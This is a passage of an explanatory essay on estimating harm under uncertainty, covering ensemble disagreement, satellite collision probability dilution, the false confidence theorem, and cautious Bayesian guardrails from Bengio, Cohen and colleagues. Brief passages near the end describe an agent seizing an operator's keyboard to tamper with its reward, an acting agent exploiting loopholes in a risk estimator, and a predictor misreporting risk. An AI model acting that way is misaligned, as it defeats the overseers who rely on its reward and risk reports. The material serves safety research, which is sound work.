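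The most common approximation is an ensemble, a set of M networks that researchers train on the same data from different random starting points. Their disagreement about the result of action a in state s is

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where fₘ is the prediction of network m and μ is the average prediction. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the idea, which is that the networks converge on the same predictions where they have data and differ elsewhere. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since they can all learn the same error from the same faulty records.

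An agent can use disagreement between networks to decide when to stop relying on its model. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner ends a simulated run when any two networks differ by more than a set amount. In a test on a simulated robot arm, the planner without this cut-off did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a cost limit to each sampled model separately. Instead of averaging the expected cost over the models, they require

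J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

where Δ is a safety margin. Among the policies that pass, the agent takes the one with the highest reward under the average model. Another constraint makes it visit states where the model is uncertain, so that it keeps learning. This exploration ends when no permitted policy would encounter enough uncertainty.

With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real dynamics. A permitted policy has an expected cost of at most d − Δ in that model and at most Δ more in reality, so its real expected cost is at most d. Vignola and colleagues prove that this holds in every episode of training with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designers choose δ. The proof covers Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that assign probabilities to whole functions. It also requires that the designers know how far the real dynamics can depart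 from their starting model, and that at least one policy be safe under all dynamics within that range.

The proof can require an enormous number of models. Suppose a randomly drawn model has a 10% chance of being close enough in any one state variable. To be 95% sure of drawing a close model, designers need 29 samples for one variable and about 30 million for seven. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples, and Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples than the bound requires were enough in practice.

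In those experiments, the agent had two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. To enforce the limits, the planner subtracted a fixed penalty for any excess cost, so the researchers still had to choose a penalty weight.

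Another experiment applied the method to a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. Gaussian processes are too slow for this task, so the model was an ensemble of five networks, first trained on 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving. The safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact. In each of three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its original policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the average estimate of collision energy lost more. The guarantee doesn't extend to the ensemble, because nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the truth.

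A small sample of models can easily miss an unlikely disaster, and a limit on every sampled model doesn't protect against a disaster that none of them predicts. If the models were independent draws from the posterior for the ramp, a sample of five would have a 5% chance of including the oil-spill theory, and a sample of thirty would have a 26% chance.

### Tests of ensemble disagreement

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of neural networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Its developers subtract the networks' disagreement from the reward so the agent avoids uncertain predictions. Over 100 predicted steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual errors, so it was very good at showing which predictions to distrust.

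The predictions disagreed far too little to reflect their actual error. If their spread measured the error correctly, about 68% of real outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the average prediction. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100. A penalty weight can make up for a constant factor, but not for one that grows as the agent predicts further ahead.

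A harm threshold depends on the size of the errors as well as how they rank. Suppose the delivery robot predicts that it will pass a pedestrian with a metre to spare, and its ensemble's predictions have a standard deviation of a third of a metre. If errors follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the chance of contact is 0.13%. If the true standard deviation is 6.6 times as large, the chance is 32%.

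Singh found two reasons for the narrow spread at long range. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The program also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, so the differences never build up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each number of steps brought it close to 68%, but large errors remained more common than the rescaled spread implied. Singh used data from one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on the robot's behaviour is unknown.

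In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested agents' predictions in unfamiliar situations. The agents learn from camera images, compress each image into a short internal code, and predict how that code will change. On four simulated tasks, the researchers started 50-step predictions from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predictions with what happened in the simulator.

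When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first, as it should be, but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the real error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree. A robot driving on ice might correctly treat its first prediction as uncertain, but then predict that it is on dry ground. The models also overestimated rewards, apparently because the trained agent was doing well in most of the familiar situations.

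The experiment may understate the problem because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states where the networks disagreed most, which leaves out any unfamiliar state where they agree from the start.

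## Why poor data can make a collision look unlikely

A risk estimate can be falsely reassuring even when engineers know exactly how poor their data are. The best-studied case comes from satellite operations, where operators must decide whether to move a satellite to avoid another object. In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) examine probability dilution, in which worse data make a collision look less likely.

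### From a miss distance to a probability

Operators first predict where the two objects will be when they are closest. Most pairs pass each other so quickly that their paths are almost straight, so only the plane at right angles to their relative motion matters, as Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, explain. The calculation uses three numbers:

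- D, the estimated miss distance in that plane;
- S, the standard deviation of the error in the objects' estimated separation, taken here to be the same in every direction;
- R, the combined radius of the two objects.

The objects collide if the true distance is less than R. Operators treat the true separation as normally distributed around the estimate and add up the probability inside a circle of radius R. When S is several times R, the result is close to

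p ≈ (R²/2S²) × e^(−D²/2S²)

Doubling R roughly quadruples the probability, so operators need to know the objects' sizes accurately. When two satellites narrowly missed each other in 2020, estimates of the collision risk ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 as details of their size, shape and paths emerged, according to C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020).

Suppose R is 10 metres and the estimated miss distance is 200 metres. NASA normally considers moving a satellite when the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000.

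| Uncertainty S | Collision probability | Above 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0007% | No |
| 100 m | 0.068% | Yes |
| 141 m | 0.092% | Yes |
| 500 m | 0.018% | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | No |

As S grows, the exponential term rises because larger errors make a hit more compatible with an estimate of 200 metres, but R²/2S² falls because the probability is spread over a larger area. The collision probability peaks when S = D/√2, which is 141 metres here, and then declines towards zero.

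The collision probability is low when the position uncertainty is 50 metres because the data show that the objects will probably miss, but at 1,000 metres it is low because the data contain little information about where the objects are. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If you know that the cars are at opposite ends, you know that they are not side by side. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, you can still say that they are probably not side by side, but only because there are many other places they could be.

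### The ceiling on the collision probability

For any given S, the probability is highest when the estimated miss distance is zero. The chance that the true distance is between r and r + dr is then (r/S²) e^(−r²/2S²) dr. Adding this up from 0 to R gives

highest possible p = 1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

At S/R = 10, this ceiling is 0.499%. The operator is therefore at least 99.5% confident of safety, even if the satellites are on a collision course and the estimate shows a direct hit.

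A low ceiling need not matter if the threshold is lower still. Balch and colleagues therefore calculated how often an operator with a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ would notice a head-on collision, in which the true miss distance is zero. The estimate still varies by chance, and under these conditions e^(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The calculated probability is therefore about equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the ceiling, and

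share of head-on collisions flagged ≈ 1 − threshold/ceiling

The last column of this table applies the same formula to NASA's threshold.

| S/R | Lowest possible confidence of safety | Flagged at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Flagged at 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.50% | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 99.88% | 64.8% | 92% |
| 34 | 99.96% | 0 | 77% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 0 | 50% |
| 71 | 99.99% | 0 | 0 |

Once S is more than about 34 times R, an operator using the higher threshold would not act on any measurement. A lower threshold raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

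### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues see probability dilution as one case of a general problem. Their theorem applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown quantity, provided the distribution has a finite density everywhere. For any true value of that quantity, and any confidence level and frequency below 100%, there is a false proposition to which the method assigns at least that much confidence at least that often.

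The proof is short:

1. Draw an interval around the true value.
2. Narrow the interval. Because the density is finite, the probability inside it shrinks towards zero.
3. Stop when that probability is below, say, 1% in at least 99% of possible datasets.
4. The proposition "the true value is outside this interval" is false, but the method gives it more than 99% confidence in at least 99% of datasets.

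Suppose the delivery robot's true stopping distance is 10 metres, and the engineers' posterior is always normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Its density never exceeds 0.4 per metre, so any interval 10 centimetres wide has at most a 4% probability. The engineers will therefore always be at least 96% confident in the false claim that the stopping distance differs from 10 metres by more than 5 centimetres.

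Poor data can make a collision look unlikely because the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite must add up to 1, a rule called additivity. When the data are too poor to support "collision", its probability is low, so the probability of "no collision" must be high. An operator can't use a single probability to express that the data support neither.

The theorem proves only that a false proposition of this kind exists. Nobody would plan a delivery around whether the stopping distance is within 5 centimetres of a number the engineers don't know. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain the bullet would land outside that circle.

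In the satellite case, however, the affected proposition is the one the operator acts on. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for other cases where the effect is large enough to matter. They found it was most severe when researchers estimate several quantities and then combine them, for example by multiplying or dividing. In one simulation, two quantities had true values of 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio was 10. Each was measured 100 times, but the measurements were so noisy that the typical error in each average was ten times the smaller quantity. In over 80% of datasets, the posterior gave a probability of 5% or less to the range from 6 to 14, which contains the true ratio. A researcher who looked only at that posterior would have been at least 95% confident, wrongly, that the ratio was outside that range.

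### The Bayesian reply

Other commenters on the LessWrong post defend the low collision probability because space is vast and satellites are small, so two objects whose positions are barely known will almost certainly miss. A faulty sensor also doesn't erase what an operator has already learned. If earlier, good readings showed a collision course, a correct update on noisy new readings would keep most of the estimated risk.

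Suppose an operator sees many encounters with D = 200 metres and S = 1,000 metres, and that true separations are spread evenly over the plane. About 1 in 20,000 of these encounters will end in a collision, which matches the calculated probability. If the operator moved the satellite every time, it would take about 20,000 manoeuvres to avoid one collision.

NASA's threshold would flag none of those collisions, so the probability can be right on average even when the threshold misses every collision. The detection rate covers only encounters that would end in a collision, and these are extremely rare. Hejduk and Snow report in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches* that even estimated miss distances under 20 metres occurred in only about 0.005% of the encounters in NASA's database.

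Multiplying the share of collisions a rule misses by how often collisions would otherwise happen combines the two ways of judging the rule. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) gives the example of a satellite with a lifetime collision risk of 4 in 10,000. If the operator detects and avoids 90% of collisions, the risk falls to 4 in 100,000. If the data are so poor that the rule detects none, the risk stays at 4 in 10,000.

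This defence requires the prior to match the actual distribution of encounters. Morris, Hejduk and Newman (2025) warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up collision probabilities may not give the true long-term frequency of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

Even with a perfect prior, the reply justifies the probability more than it justifies how operators use it. As with the robot's ramp, an operator who can easily gather more data has good reason to do so before relying on a low probability, but comparing the probability with a threshold doesn't account for that option.

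### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the usual calculation misleads but blame its use of a flat prior over positions in the plane, which are then converted into distances. A flat prior over positions isn't flat over distances, because a ring 100 metres from the centre has ten times the area of an equally thin ring at 10 metres. With poor data, the extra prior weight on large distances dominates the result.

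One method works with the distance directly. It defines confidence in a collision as the probability that the measured distance would be at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were exactly R. If the satellites are on a collision course, this method gives "no collision" more than 95% confidence in at most 5% of datasets, however noisy the data.

To test this, Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that would just touch, with R = 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99. They drew 100,000 measurements at each noise level. The Bayesian confidence in safety rose as the noise increased, while the confidence from their own method averaged about 50%. In one example, with a measured distance of 5 and S = 2.5, their method gave 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% for the Bayesian posterior.

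An operator can use that 22% to test whether the data can rule out a collision, but shouldn't read it as the chance of one. With D = 200 metres, S = 1,000 metres and R = 10 metres, the same method gives a 98% confidence in collision because the data clearly can't rule one out, although perhaps 1 in 20,000 such encounters would end in a collision.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that the confidence distribution is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is more than 2". In their counterexample, the true distance is 2, but the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that a satellite operator cares only about a one-sided claim, so the objection matters more for other uses. They also acknowledge that nobody has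 worked out in general which claims suffer from false confidence.

### Belief that doesn't add up to one

Martin and colleagues prefer to give up additivity. Martin (2019) argues in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* that when data are uninformative, we should be able to assign little belief to both a proposition and its opposite. Dropping additivity is not enough, so Martin adds a validity condition, under which a false proposition may receive belief of 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of datasets.

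The 2021 reply shows how to build such beliefs from a confidence distribution. Each possible distance gets a plausibility between 0 and 1, which is highest at the median of the distribution. The belief in a claim is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible distance that would make the claim false.

Here is the result for the encounter with D = 200 metres and S = 141 metres:

| | Collision | No collision | Uncommitted |
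|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.09% | 99.91% | none |
| Non-additive belief | 0 | 26% | 74% |

The operator can see from the second row that the data don't establish safety. But the method does not determine whether to move the satellite, and somebody still has to decide how much uncommitted belief is acceptable.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point mass in the confidence distribution*, defend the confidence distribution against this alternative. They point out that the confidence distribution can assign nonzero confidence to a distance of exactly zero, which violates the theorem's requirement of a finite density. They also distinguish probability dilution from false confidence, and argue that an operator who cares about only one proposition doesn't need protection against every false one.

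Lee and Lee describe a drawback of that protection in their null belief theorem. For any true value, one can choose an interval around it that receives zero belief as often as one likes. If two satellites will just touch, the non-additive belief in a collision is zero half the time. An operator who dismissed a collision whenever belief in it was low would therefore miss half of these collisions. This is a fair warning about using belief alone, but under Martin's approach low belief in a collision is not evidence of safety. The operator would also have to check whether a collision remained plausible, and Lee and Lee accept that belief and plausibility could be used together.

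### What the remedies cost

Balch and colleagues propose the simpler rule of keeping the objects' uncertainty regions from overlapping. In the plane of the encounter, a region extending three standard deviations from the estimate contains the true separation 98.9% of the time. If an operator acts whenever that region touches the circle of radius R, at most 1.1% of collision courses will go unflagged, whatever the value of S.

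Another remedy is to recalculate the probability with smaller and smaller values of S and use the highest result. In one archived NASA encounter described by Hejduk and colleagues, this raised the probability from 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, well above the threshold. The method assumes that better tracking would shrink the uncertainty without changing the estimated miss distance, but new tracking usually changes both.

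Hejduk and Snow counted how often each rule would have required action, using NASA data from October 2018 to December 2023. The last two columns of this table show these counts as events per spacecraft per year, one day before the closest approach. The detection rates come from the formulas above, assuming a head-on collision with R = 10 metres.

| Rule | Flagged, S = 100 m | Flagged, S = 1,000 m | Events a year, 600–800 km orbit | Events a year, 350–500 km orbit |
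|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 0 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Highest probability above 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 17% | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| Three-sigma overlap | 99% | 99% | 78 | 247 |

The overlap rule protects best, but a satellite in the higher orbit would have to move about every five days, and one in the lower orbit, where air resistance makes paths harder to predict, on two days out of three. Almost all of these manoeuvres would be needless, since collisions hardly ever happen. Hejduk and colleagues found in 2019 that using a 90% region instead of a 99% one made little difference to the number of manoeuvres. They add that Balch has acknowledged the rule may not be workable in practice.

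Using the highest probability is much less burdensome, but it gives much less protection than its name suggests. With R = 10 metres, it never flags an estimated miss of more than about 607 metres. When S is 1,000 metres, it fails to flag most head-on collisions, because their estimated misses are larger than that.

Better tracking is the only remedy that can both improve detection and reduce needless manoeuvres. NASA usually discovers an encounter about seven days ahead and updates the prediction three times a day. The 2019 study of encounters with diluted probabilities found 59 above the normal threshold three days ahead but only 33 one day ahead. Operators therefore wait as long as they can before committing to a manoeuvre, but waiting doesn't help if no sensor can observe the other object again in time.

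### What operators do now

NASA presumes that two objects will miss each other unless there is good evidence that they might collide, which in practice means a collision probability above 10⁻⁴ from reliable data. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues recommended that operators treat a low probability from poor data like any other low probability.

Hejduk and Snow argue partly from debris that nobody can track. A NASA simulation they describe had about 300,000 objects in low orbit that were large enough to disable a satellite, and about 92% of them were too small for current tracking. Operators already accept the risk from those objects, so Hejduk and Snow think it would be inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres when operators have poor data on a tracked object. Manoeuvres also use fuel, interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks.

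This is a good reason not to move for every vague threat. But unlike an object that nobody can see, which an operator can do nothing about, a poorly tracked object can sometimes be tracked better.

The collision probability remains the standard measure. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) explains why it was chosen to check compliance with NASA's requirements, and notes that common ways of calculating it can fail in a small fraction of encounters. Hejduk and Snow wrote in 2024 that all current best-practice handbooks recommended it. NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook*, published in August 2026, made only minor changes to the main text.

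Some operators add a check for dilution. Satcat's *Pc dilution* describes a platform for operators that uses the highest-probability method and recommends asking for more tracking when the uncertainty is large. NASA's specialists have become more open to that method. In 2019 they expected it to create too much work once a new radar began finding more debris, but by 2024 they thought operators could probably handle the extra events.

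Researchers, including staff of the European and French space agencies, are also trying non-additive belief on real warnings. *Treatment of epistemic uncertainty in conjunction analysis* (Sanchez et al., 2024) uses it to classify encounters by how much confidence in the collision probability the data allow.

### Other risk estimates

Poor data can make harm look likely or unlikely, depending on the prior. The poorer the data, the closer the estimated probability stays to the share of the prior that counts as harm. That share is small for a collision, which occupies a tiny part of the plane, but a uniform prior over rates of harm gives an estimated rate of 50% before any trials.

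The satellite problem therefore also arises when harm requires several uncertain quantities to fall within a narrow range and the errors are much wider than that range. The delivery robot meets these conditions whenever it predicts how close it will pass to a pedestrian. Suppose it makes contact if it comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, and its camera locates people to within 0.2 metres. If the camera shows someone directly in its path, the robot calculates a 96% chance of contact and stops.

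Now suppose the lens is dirty and the standard deviation rises to 5 metres. If the robot has no earlier sighting to rely on, the calculated chance of contact can't exceed 0.5%, wherever the pedestrian appears to be, so a robot with a 1% limit would always drive on.

Stopping a robot is much less disruptive than manoeuvring a satellite, so engineers could reasonably require the robot to stop whenever its position errors are too large. Without such a rule, training could make the problem worse. If the robot is rewarded for deliveries and only has to keep the calculated risk below 1%, it completes more deliveries with a dirty lens than with a clean one, so the reward gives it no incentive to clean the lens.

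## Upper bounds on harm from the most cautious plausible theory

On the delivery robot's ramp, the averaged harm probability was only 0.66%, although the risk was 50% under one of the three theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the average with the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the member who is right, but the most worried member's estimate of the risk is never lower than the correct one.

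If every theory counted as plausible, the robot would never move, because somebody can always invent a theory in which an action ends in disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore give two rules for choosing the theory, one for independent data and one for dependent data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting estimate is an upper bound on the true risk.

### The two rules

The independent-data rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability it gives for the action. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. With probability 1, there is some finite number of observations after which the estimate is never below the true harm probability. The proof assumes that:

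- the engineers have a list of theories, which can be infinite as long as they can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero;
- no two theories predict exactly the same data;
- the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- the engineers can calculate the posterior exactly.

Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so engineers can't tell whether they have made enough.

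A learning robot's data are seldom independent, because what it has learned affects where it goes and therefore what it observes next. The dependent-data rule doesn't need independence, and it allows several theories to predict the same data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it)

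where the engineers choose α between 0 and 1. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps, so a smaller α makes the rule more cautious.

This rule's guarantee applies from the first step. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true harm probability for any action. Unlucky observations can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

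The engineers therefore have to know roughly what prior they gave the true theory, without knowing which theory it is. If they list 1,000 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. Some theoretical work uses a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write down a theory. A true theory 1,000 bits long would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be even smaller.

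### The ramp and the dirty lens

On the ramp, the posterior is 90% for dry, 9% for damp and 1% for oil, and the chances of hitting someone are 0.1%, 0.8% and 50%. With a limit of 1%, the rules give:

| Rule | Theories that count | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All three, weighted | 0.66% | Allow |
| Independent-data rule | Oil | 50% | Block |
| Dependent-data rule, α = 0.05 | Dry and damp | 0.8% | Allow |
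| Dependent-data rule, α = 0.005 | All three | 50% | Block |

The independent-data rule picks the oil theory because its product, 0.5%, is the largest. The dependent-data rule drops that theory once α is above its posterior of 1%. If these percentages were also the engineers' priors and there was oil on the ramp, α = 0.005 would guarantee only about a 50% probability that the bound is valid. Guaranteeing a 95% probability would require α below 0.0005.

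The independent-data rule isn't always cautious. If oil caused a collision on 5% of trips instead of 50%, the dry theory would have the largest product and the estimate would be 0.1%, lower than the average of 0.21%. But if the dry and damp theories gave zero risk, the rule would pick the oil theory even if its posterior were one in a billion.

The dependent-data rule also helps with the dirty camera lens, which kept the robot's calculated risk below 0.5% wherever the pedestrian seemed to be. Suppose the engineers divide the yard into patches with the same area as the contact zone, about 0.8 square metres, and for each patch include the theory that the pedestrian is in it. With α = 0.005, the robot stops whenever the pedestrian appears to be within about 5.9 metres of the contact zone. With patches a tenth of the size, that distance falls to 2.2 metres. Smaller patches have smaller priors,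 so the engineers would also have to lower α to keep the same protection.

### When the true theory is missing

Neither bound holds if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example that fits the yard. Suppose the engineers start with even odds on two theories, that the robot meets a pedestrian on 70% of crossings or on 30%, and consider no others. The true figure is 50%. If crossings with a pedestrian outnumber those without by ten, the odds favour the 70% theory by about 4,800 to 1. The difference between the two counts drifts at random, so the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

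In other cases the posterior does settle on the listed theory that best predicts the data, but that theory can still be badly wrong about harm. If the real danger on the ramp is a loose paving stone, even the highest of the three estimates might be too low, and no choice of α would correct it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a simple decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. There were ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features set at random. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and the agent started by treating them all as equally likely.

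If a single reward went above a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the researchers counted as a death. This set reward against safety, since the arms that paid best were also the most likely to explode. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 for each setting. At each step, the agent could not choose any arm whose estimated risk was above a threshold, and the episode ended if this ruled out every arm. The researchers compared four ways of estimating the risk, including one that cheated by using the true theory:

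| Estimate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Independent-data rule | Few | Low |
| Dependent-data rule, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low |
| Dependent-data rule, medium α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
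| Dependent-data rule, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths began to reduce it |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk didn't make a 10% threshold safe. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying during the episode. To keep the risk for the whole episode to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.2% per step.

The cautious rules had no clear advantage over the average in this experiment. With a low α, they prevented deaths mostly by forbidding nearly everything. With a medium α, the dependent-data rule sometimes did better than the average and sometimes worse. However, the test favours the average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Engineers rarely have a prior that good, and the experiment doesn't show how the rules compare when the prior is wrong.

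In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and nothing stopped it. The dependent-data estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. That guarantee is easy to beat, because with 1,024 equally likely theories the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. When α was large, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding. It did well overall because of its results on less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

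### Harm that happened and harm that someone recorded

A Bayesian estimate learns about harm from records, so it can fail in the same way as a cost signal with a faulty sensor. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions about everything except the harm variable. In the first, the variable is 1 when harm happens, and in the second, it is 1 when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict identical data, so no amount of data changes their relative probabilities.

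When collisions go unrecorded, the data lower the probability of the correct theory. Suppose the robot's engineers give each theory a probability of 50%. On route C, where the robot drives in reverse, it hits someone on 3% of trips but records a collision on only 0.05%. Before the first reverse trip, the average risk is 1.5%, above a 1% limit. After 100 reverse trips with no recorded collisions, the probability of the correct theory is about 5%. The average risk has fallen to 0.19%, although the robot has probably hit about three people.

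With a small α, the dependent-data rule keeps both theories as long as the records are accurate. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can block the first attempt to tamper. Similarly, a robot with α = 0.005 would never take route C, so it would never collect the misleading data.

This answer is only partial, as Bengio and colleagues present it. It doesn't cover a sensor that breaks by itself, or records that were wrong from the start, like the hospital reports that missed half of the harm. It also requires that the engineers thought of unrecorded collisions, or at least used a list of theories broad enough to include them.

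### Over-caution and the mentor

Suppose one theory matches the true one until the robot first carries a red box, and then predicts a disaster. No data can separate the two theories before then. If α is small enough to keep this theory among the plausible ones, the robot will never carry a red box. Bengio and colleagues list such over-caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

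*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a mentor. The agent selects theories in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories.

Suppose a delivery by the ramp earns 10 and a collision costs 1,000. The expected value of the trip is 9 if the ramp is dry, 2 if it is damp and −490 if there is oil on it. At β = 0.95, the agent considers only the dry and damp theories, so the worst case is 2 and it takes the ramp. At β = 0.995, it also considers oil, so it prefers to stay put. (Cohen and Hutter scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

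An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. At each step, it:

1. draws one theory about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, at random from its posteriors;
2. works out how much reward the mentor would earn if both were right;
3. hands over if that exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

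Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove a safety result. For an event that has never happened, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the true theory's prior. The proof uses a theory like the one about the red box, which matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Its prior is c times w. If the agent keeps this theory, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but a program must be able to detect it within the computing limits that the agent's theories allow.

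The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 to keep the probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w much larger.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that will almost certainly never run somebody over before the mentor has may also never call an ambulance before the mentor has. A pessimistic agent can still do better than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

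In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning to tampering. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's real satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories must judge this action by whichever theory predicts less reward.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that uses no reward and only imitates a demonstrator. The agent applies the α rule that the 2024 paper later adopted to decide which theories about the demonstrator to keep, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns to it. Suppose it keeps one theory in which the demonstrator brakes 70% of the time and swerves 30%, and another in which the demonstrator brakes 90% of the time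 and swerves 10%. The agent then brakes with probability 70%, swerves with probability 10%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time.

One experiment tested this on a simulated travel agent choosing restaurants for clients who leave if the recommendations don't suit them. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,000 requests, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The imitator had about half a million theories to choose from, and the true one was among them.

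### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate the posterior for realistic problems, but finding the theories that the α rule keeps is much harder. They also want a way to assign a probability to harm described in ordinary language, and theories that explain only part of the world, since a complete one would be too large to search. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful that more computing power will bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety would improve as systems grow. He also asks how to make sure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

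A neural network that estimates harm might also develop aims of its own and misreport the risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training method makes this very unlikely. Their design, called Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements in ordinary language.

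The predictor's training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". If a flat-earth website says that the Earth accelerates upwards, the data record that the website said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The training process trains the predictor only to approximate the posterior for a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Separate code, which people can audit, takes any actions and controls which answers are released.

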